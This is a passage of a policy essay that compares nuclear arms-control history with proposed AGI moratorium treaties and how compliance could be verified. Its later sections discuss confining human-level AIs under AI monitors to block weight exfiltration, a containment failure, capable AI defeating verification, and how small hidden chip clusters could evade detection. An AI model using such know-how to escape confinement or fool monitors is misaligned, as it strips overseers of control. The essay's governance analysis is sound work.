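On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority with its own inspectors. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would disarm in stages as the controls took effect. Baruch based his plan on an earlier American draft that did not mention punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, he added "immediate and certain" penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council.

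Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans wanted controls before they disarmed, while the Soviets wanted a ban before they discussed controls. Each proposal put the risk on the other side. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

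A better compromise on inspections probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving it out. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his either. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

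Truman's government took something like Tegmark's first step at home. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put nuclear technology under government rather than private control. The government then used its monopoly to make more bombs. A government that feared its own AI companies might likewise take control of AGI and keep developing it.

An AGI moratorium would be easier than the Baruch Plan in one respect, because nobody has AGI yet and neither country would have to give up a stockpile. But the dispute over which steps should come first could return in another form. If both countries stopped today, American laboratories would still be ahead, and Chinese officials might see inspectors as a way to keep China behind.

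### Banning tests

The two powers next tried to restrict nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban on 31 October 1958, and within days all three had stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections. France, which hadn't joined them, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

The informal pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and did so the next day. The United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. A series of tests takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists had been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. An informal pause on AGI would have the same weakness, because a company could keep buying chips and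 improving its software, then start training on the day the pause ended.

In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, the international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, public protests about radiation had pushed them towards the treaty. They could also detect the banned tests from outside each other's territory, whereas underground tests were easier to confuse with earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, and the nuclear powers went on using them to develop new weapons.

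During those talks Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's bomb programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, although he and Mao Zedong had already fallen out. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### How the rivals wrote the NPT

Both powers had reason to worry about more countries getting nuclear weapons. In March 1963, Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations, which he called the greatest possible danger. The UN General Assembly had already unanimously backed an Irish call for negotiations to prevent this spread in 1961.

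The biggest obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was West Germany. Washington had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies would crew together, and Moscow would not accept a treaty that gave West Germans a share in nuclear weapons. After the Americans dropped the proposal, the two sides agreed on most of the treaty's central wording by the end of 1966. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* records that on 24 August 1967 the two countries separately submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Both drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two countries hadn't settled it yet.

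The finished treaty lets countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but forbids them to give those weapons to anyone else. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept these inspections.

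In return, Article IV promises the non-nuclear states access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The nuclear powers had to offer something because the other countries had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", according to American records quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. The records also show that American negotiators wanted to make the treaty more balanced by placing obligations on the nuclear powers. But Article VI has no deadline, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

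Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a university-style lecture, describes this as the right of countries that feel threatened to acquire their own weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The same clause would be more dangerous in an AGI treaty, because a country that already had large data centres could start training as soon as the three months ended.

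Offering peaceful nuclear technology also risked helping states build weapons. India, which never signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AGI moratorium would probably reward its members with tool AI, which carries a similar risk because the chips that run it can also train more powerful systems.

### Why two enemies enforced it together

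Political scientists used to explain the NPT either as a grand bargain, which most countries joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel, in which the two superpowers forced weaker states to comply. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that neither explanation is complete without the other.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, most countries will give up the bomb if they can expect their neighbours to do the same, but a few want it regardless. If nobody stops those few, the rest have to reconsider. The superpowers can stop them, but a superpower that threatens its own ally may drive that ally towards its rival, so each wants the other to be equally strict. Even together, the superpowers can coerce only a few countries, so most have to comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers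 reacted when states failed to join or obey the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and found support for it. They conclude that the NPT and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

They trace the superpowers' motive to the trouble that France and China caused their allies after getting the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about Germany, and that the Americans changed course because Soviet missiles could by then reach the United States. On his account, the two powers cooperated once each was vulnerable to the other. That would fit Tegmark's theory quite well, provided leaders came to see AGI as a danger to their own countries.

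Coe and Vaynman's other condition looks favourable for AGI at the moment, because few countries can train frontier models and the United States and China would have few to coerce. But both would have to take part in the coercion. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The theory doesn't cover this question.

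*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of why NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, gives less credit to cooperation between rivals. It argues that the Cold War gave holdouts chances to evade pressure, and that the United States could pursue a tougher policy once it was the only superpower. If so, two rivals may be worse enforcers than a single dominant country, and the United States would be badly placed to enforce an agreement alone if China had nearly caught up with it.

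### Guarantees, threats and export controls

The United States offered some countries protection so that they wouldn't need their own nuclear weapons. According to American Affairs, Spain and Japan have the technical ability to build them but are content to rely on America's. An AGI moratorium couldn't copy this directly, since neither the United States nor China would have an AGI to protect other countries with. They could still offer those countries ordinary military protection, or treat an attack on them by a state with illegal AGI as an attack on themselves.

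The United States also threatened its allies. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) says American governments used their power to "persuade and coerce adversaries as well as allies". South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel, but gave this up in 1976, after American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance. Taiwan stopped similar work under American pressure in the 1970s, then resumed it. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor it would have used for this work. Both South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence, so they could not easily refuse.

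The superpowers occasionally acted together against a particular country. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, American intelligence confirmed it, and pressure from both countries and Western Europe led South Africa to abandon the test. South Africa still built six bombs, then dismantled them shortly before joining the NPT in 1991.

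India's test led the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on conditions for their exports so that a customer turned away by one supplier could not simply go to another. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that the spread of the bomb depends largely on whether suppliers behave as a cartel, because competition between them makes it easier to buy the necessary technology. A joint regime for AGI would need a similar cartel for chips, and the United States would have to coordinate its export controls with China instead of using them against it.

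Sanctions also work better when rivals impose them together, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), because joint sanctions close off more markets and sources of supply. Russia and China supported UN sanctions on North Korea and helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Since 2018, the year Trump left the Iran deal, China has asked for sanctions relief for North Korea. Russia buys arms from North Korea and Iran for its war in Ukraine, and now opposes American efforts to restrain them. Washington and Beijing both opposed an Iranian bomb in September, but that is much easier than imposing sanctions together.

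The United States relaxed its opposition to other states' nuclear programmes when another goal mattered more. Harold Brown, defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". One of the studies in Maddux's forum finds that when Washington couldn't stop Israel, South Africa or Pakistan from building a bomb, it tried to stop them from testing or announcing it. If AGI becomes dangerous as soon as somebody builds it, there may be no similar fallback.

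### How many countries got the bomb?

Five states had nuclear weapons when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, not counting Israel, which probably had its first weapons by then. American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build them. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), only five more states built them, including Israel, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. That leaves nine nuclear-armed states today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left.

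The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not account for the whole difference between the 15 or 25 nuclear-armed countries Kennedy spoke of and today's nine. Kennedy said only that such a number was possible, and a country with an incentive to build a bomb may also have good reasons not to. The bomb was expensive, and many governments had little use for it. Still, more than 30 countries explored building one at some point, and pressure changed some of their decisions, as in South Korea and Taiwan.

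By the standards of arms control this is a success, but an AGI moratorium could hardly afford four exceptions.

### The test ban that needs 44 countries

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed, and binds all its members equally. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, after India had blocked agreement at the Geneva disarmament conference. India objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date.

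The test ban treaty is still not in force. It names 44 countries that had nuclear reactors when diplomats negotiated it, and all of them must ratify it before it takes effect. Some of the nuclear powers insisted on this so that they would not be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratification is missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. 179 countries have ratified, but North Korea alone could keep the treaty out of force even if the other eight ratified.

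Verification isn't the main obstacle to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. More than 90% of the 337 planned facilities in its monitoring network are already operating, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and no president has submitted the treaty for another vote.

The NPT's conditions for taking effect were much easier to meet. It needed ratification by only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries, so it took effect in March 1970 without France, China, India, Pakistan or Israel. Negotiators of an AGI moratorium would have to choose between the two approaches. If they required North Korea to ratify, the moratorium might never take effect, but otherwise the United States and China would have to accept limits while a country that might build AGI stayed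 outside the agreement.

Yet governments have mostly obeyed the CTBT without being legally bound by it. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. This is the best evidence in nuclear history that the leading powers can restrain themselves along with everyone else. But the United States stopped testing only in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and could study its weapons with computers and laboratory experiments instead.

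The restraint on nuclear testing also looks fragile. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny, and said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in November 2026 that Moscow still observes its moratorium but would respond if anyone else tested.

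### What if the leaders are bound too?

| Agreement | What the two leaders would give up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The bomb, or the attempt to build one | Never adopted |
| Testing pause, 1958–61 | All tests | Collapsed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | In force, but France and China stayed out |
| NPT, 1968 | No weapons, only a promise to negotiate | In force, with 191 members |
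| CTBT, 1996 | All tests | Mostly obeyed, not in force |

The agreements that required the least of the United States and the Soviet Union were the most successful. This is the strongest reason to think that an AGI moratorium would be harder to reach than the NPT. The two countries enforced the NPT partly because it protected their own position, and the Quincy Institute still recommends nuclear cooperation to Washington, Moscow and Beijing, arguing that it preserves their dominance. A moratorium would not give the countries enforcing it a similar advantage. It would also need its strictest inspections in the two countries most able to build AGI, whereas the IAEA mostly inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons.

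However, a rule is easier to defend to other countries when the countries that wrote it must also follow it. India could not complain of second-class status if the United States and China had also given up AGI, and a government that wanted to build it would lose its best excuse. Resentment of the NPT's unequal terms has lasted for half a century. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds that the treaty's members were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful technology after their review conference in the spring.

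How much this resentment matters is less clear. That conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, but Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each failure on a single regional dispute, this time over Iran. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely even though many considered it unjust. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, finds only thin evidence that disarmament by the nuclear powers affects whether other countries seek the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes because they needed American protection, not because they thought the rules were fair.

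Equal terms might therefore make other countries somewhat more willing to join a moratorium, but they would help less in getting the United States and China to agree to one, which has to happen first. The Baruch Plan failed at that step, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on its terms. Tegmark would answer that the cases differ, because Truman and Stalin both wanted the bomb and nobody should want a machine that nobody can control.

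The NPT is a weaker precedent for a moratorium than for a deal in which the United States and China both build AGI and stop everyone else from doing so. Governments that love power might prefer that deal. But if Tegmark is right about the control problem, it would let the two countries most likely to cause a disaster keep building AGI.

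## What would a moratorium treaty prohibit, and could compliance be checked?

Inspectors couldn't enforce a treaty that simply banned AGI, because nobody can tell in advance whether a particular training run will produce it. Most proposed treaties therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which inspectors can count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt, based partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

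### Four designs

The draft closest to Tegmark's prediction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Bourgon runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. A developer who wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

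These limits are strict. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the training limit by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep selling those models but couldn't train better ones at that scale. However, the treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft targets superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

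*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals. *Local detours on A Narrow Path* describes the plan's first phase as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, to give people time to develop safe ones.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty wouldn't ban any amount of training outright, so a company could build AGI if it kept passing the audits.

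The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a deal called Plan A. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a blogger who contributed to the plan, explains the terms. The United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that each country can audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate in both countries, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

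Plan A pauses at a level of AI that is already AGI by Tegmark's definition, so it is a moratorium only on superintelligence. Companies would sell AGI for years before the control problem was solved. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

| | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Plan A |
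|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned? | Large training runs and research that leads to superintelligence | Large training runs | Nothing outright | AI above a rising ceiling |
| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed from 10²² | 10²⁷ FLOP, with a licence needed from 10²⁵ | A level of compute that triggers audits | Capability |
| Who inspects? | A new technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Licensing authorities, later international bodies | AI safety institutes | American and Chinese auditors |
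| What ends the restriction? | Agreement that superintelligence can be built safely | 20 years | Passing the audits | Confidence that AI is aligned, around 2040 |
| National standards first? | No | Mostly | No | No |

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so they set their limit low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, projected that about 30 models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. All of them would exceed MIRI's limit at least a hundredfold, but ControlAI's would allow any that stayed below 10²⁷ and had a licence. Anthony Aguirre, Tegmark's colleague at the Future of Life Institute, also puts the limit at 10²⁷. Companies would find it easier to accept a limit above most of today's models, but if their leaders are right that AGI is two to five years away, such a limit may be too high to stop them from building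 it.

Only ControlAI's plan roughly follows Tegmark's order, with individual countries passing licensing laws before international institutions are set up. In Plan A, the American president proposes a deal to China because slowing down alone looks too dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their draft treaty does require national laws, but mainly to carry out the treaty, like the law Congress passed in 1998 for the chemical weapons treaty. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and also seek an international agreement.

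MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests a gradual route to its treaty. Both countries would start by tracking the AI chips within their borders and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other about major training runs, before negotiating any limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 fits this route, but neither government has announced that it will tell the other about training runs.

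### "Until the control problem has been solved"

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would decide when to lift the ban. They would be the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, which can act only by consensus, so either could keep the ban in place indefinitely, even if every AI researcher thought the problem was solved. Either country could also withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which the other parties could act to make sure it couldn't build superintelligence.

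As evidence, Scher and colleagues suggest a record of several years in which researchers have solved alignment problems, and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A moratorium with all these conditions could continue for many years after the control problem is solved.

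The record would have to come from models the treaty allows, which might be poor evidence about AGI. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when people may be unable to recover from a failure. The treaty would thus forbid the experiments that could best show whether control works. The kind of mathematical guarantee Tegmark wants would avoid this difficulty, but nobody knows how to produce one.

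Plan A gets the evidence by building human-level AI and confining it. Its data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the confined AIs did. Billions of these confined AIs would then work on alignment. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for alignment research an "irresponsible gamble", because early AGIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly or might not be controllable. Containment can also fail, as it did before the attack on Hugging Face, although Plan A's would be much stricter.

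ControlAI's proposed 20-year moratorium would avoid an argument about whether the evidence justifies ending it, but it could expire before the problem is solved. MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a deal that long would collapse, citing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

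Judgments about the evidence would also affect who gains power. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that fear of a common danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or who sets the limits. He thinks Washington would reject Plan A because it gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. The same dispute could return when the countries considered lifting a ban. The leading country would have a reason to declare the control problem solved, and its rival would have a reason to ask for more tests until it had caught up.

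### Counting and locating the chips

Every method of checking compliance depends on knowing where the chips are. New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms supply the special memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a declared data centre. Under the MIRI draft, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

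The treaty couldn't work without Taiwan, but China wouldn't accept Taiwan as an equal party because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without belonging to the NPT. China has its own growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

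Finding the chips that already exist is harder. The draft gives each government 120 days to register its clusters and move them into declared facilities, and inspectors would compare the register with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites.

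Satellites can find a data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s, which uses around 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container and use about as much electricity as an ordinary commercial customer, of which there are millions.

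Those figures apply when nobody is trying to hide anything. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although larger sites in that range would be hard to hide.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras in a declared data centre and stay on site. The operator would have to give two weeks' notice before moving a chip, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had seen it destroyed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that such physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access.

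Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so linking the chips with slow cables could prevent training while still letting a company serve its customers. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and network traffic, or rerun part of a company's declared work to check the results. If they still couldn't tell, they could cut the power, which would reliably stop training but also stop permitted uses.

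Better ways to check compliance would let more of the chips stay on without revealing commercial or military secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to check claims about AI could reduce international tension. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, and on chips that report their location or do not run without a licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that making such chips secure against governments would take two to five years, while weaker versions would be ready in months. Plan A's designers think their monitoring technology would take one or two years.

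| Task | Possible now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow new chips from the factory | Yes, with access to a few companies | Theft or smuggling on the way |
| Find data centres above 10 megawatts | Mostly | Deliberate concealment |
| Find much smaller ones | Not reliably | They look like ordinary buildings |
| Watch declared sites and cut their power | Yes | Armies may refuse entry |
| Tell training from other work | Partly | Operators may disguise it |
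| Control chips remotely | Still research | Owners may hack the controls |
| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Yes | Small projects have few insiders |

A ban on training is easier to check than a ban on dangerous uses of AI. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart. When he and his colleagues wrote their draft, they thought inspectors could mostly ignore what existing models were doing, because those models couldn't do much to advance AI research. That assumption may now be out of date, given the signs of recursive self-improvement that TC260 has reported. Inspectors might therefore have to continuously monitor what models produce, which would be far more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI might defeat the verification methods.

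Rules on weapons would be even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI. A ban on training large models might therefore be easier to verify than the promise on military AI that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen.

### Spies, interviews and informants

People can reveal a project that satellites miss. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. Whistleblowers would be able to contact the technical body confidentially. Both countries would keep spying, and each would promise not to obstruct the other's remote monitoring, including by satellite.

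These methods work best against large projects, which more people know about. They would also work better in some countries than in others. A Chinese engineer who reported an army project to a foreign inspector would be taking an enormous risk, whatever protection the treaty offered.

### How long would a violation take?

An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If about 40% of that is useful work, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴. To find how long a run takes, divide its total FLOP by the number of chips and by the useful operations per second. For 1,000 chips and MIRI's limit, that is

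10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. With 16 chips it is about 156 million seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% useful work, so in their calculation 16 chips need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 7.3 days to reach 10²². Either way, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to be much use.

The next table uses 4 × 10¹⁴ throughout. The middle column gives 10²⁶, the figure in both the FRONTIER Act and China's draft export controls.

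| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP (ControlAI's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |

A site with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. ControlAI's limit is much easier to police because it permits a thousand times as much training, so even 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to exceed it.

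Better algorithms shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer would need 27 times less compute, so the 16 chips could match the original five-year result in 67 days. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, the chips would take 27 days instead of two years.

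The 67-day run would use about 4 × 10²² FLOP, well below the ban threshold of 10²⁴. It would still need approval, but inspectors could enforce that requirement only if they knew about the run, and a cluster of 16 chips is exempt from monitoring. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower the ban threshold to about 4 × 10²² FLOP and the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to less than one.

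If progress were faster and the compute requirement fell fivefold each year, the 16 chips would need only two weeks after three years. If it fell tenfold each year, they would need less than two days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A discovery of that size, combined with three years of progress at the usual rate, would reduce the 67 days to nine.

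### Can a treaty ban an idea?

Because training an AI to a given level of capability takes less compute over time, MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. The US has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Such restrictions would be even harder to enforce for AI, because a better algorithm can fit in a notebook, and the people who could discover one are spread among companies and universities in many countries.

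Plan A also tries to slow the search for better algorithms, but it requires AI research to be public. In the online discussion of AI 2040, one reader called this requirement a fatal weakness, since somebody might publish an algorithm that would let a superintelligence run on modest hardware. He wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter measures if there was enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

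Someone else objected that if officials from both countries sat in each other's laboratories, as the reader suggested, both governments would learn about the dangerous algorithm and each could secretly use it. The deal would then survive only if both governments saw that running the algorithm was against their own interests, which was Tegmark's original argument. Inspections could have brought the two governments to that point, but they wouldn't help much afterwards.

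### Secret military projects

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid 1.5% of the roughly 1.1 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, it would have about 17,000. By the same arithmetic as before, these could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days and 10²⁶ in under six months. The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because it would have far less compute than an open one. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about this and differing intuitions among members of the team.

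The MIRI draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. This might persuade armies to accept the treaty, but it would also make those sites the best places to cheat. A country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection at short notice, but the Executive Council would have to approve it, and the council's decisions need the consent of both the United States and China. As the draft stands, each could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it.

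Imperfect verification can still change what a government would choose. In the simple model of the race, with a disaster ten times as bad as defeat, a treaty that cut the rival's chance of building AGI from 90% to 10% would lower the highest risk of disaster at which racing is worthwhile from 66% to 11%. Compliance would then be worthwhile for a government that puts the risk at 15%, but not for one that puts it at 5%.

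### Surveillance and concentrated power

A treaty that tracks researchers and approves training runs would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse. They expect that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. They want the new powers to be narrow, transparent and jointly controlled by several countries.

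Their reply is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. Someone who expects it in a century, or never, would accept the surveillance for little benefit. The reply is also more reassuring in countries with independent courts. In China, the treaty would give the state another reason to question scientists and watch where they work.

How much surveillance the treaty needs also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Few individuals own 16 H100s, so the MIRI draft would leave hobbyists alone at first. If people could eventually train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, governments would have to monitor homes or give up on enforcement. The draft's research ban is partly an attempt to avoid that choice. Scher and colleagues don't know whether monitoring consumer computers is possible, and they consider it morally undesirable in any case.

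Ending the moratorium could also concentrate power. If a single international project built the first superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues suggest, the governments in charge of it would have the monopoly that Ball fears. Plan A is meant to avoid this by keeping several companies in business and making their AI available to everyone, but that means allowing AGI much earlier.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

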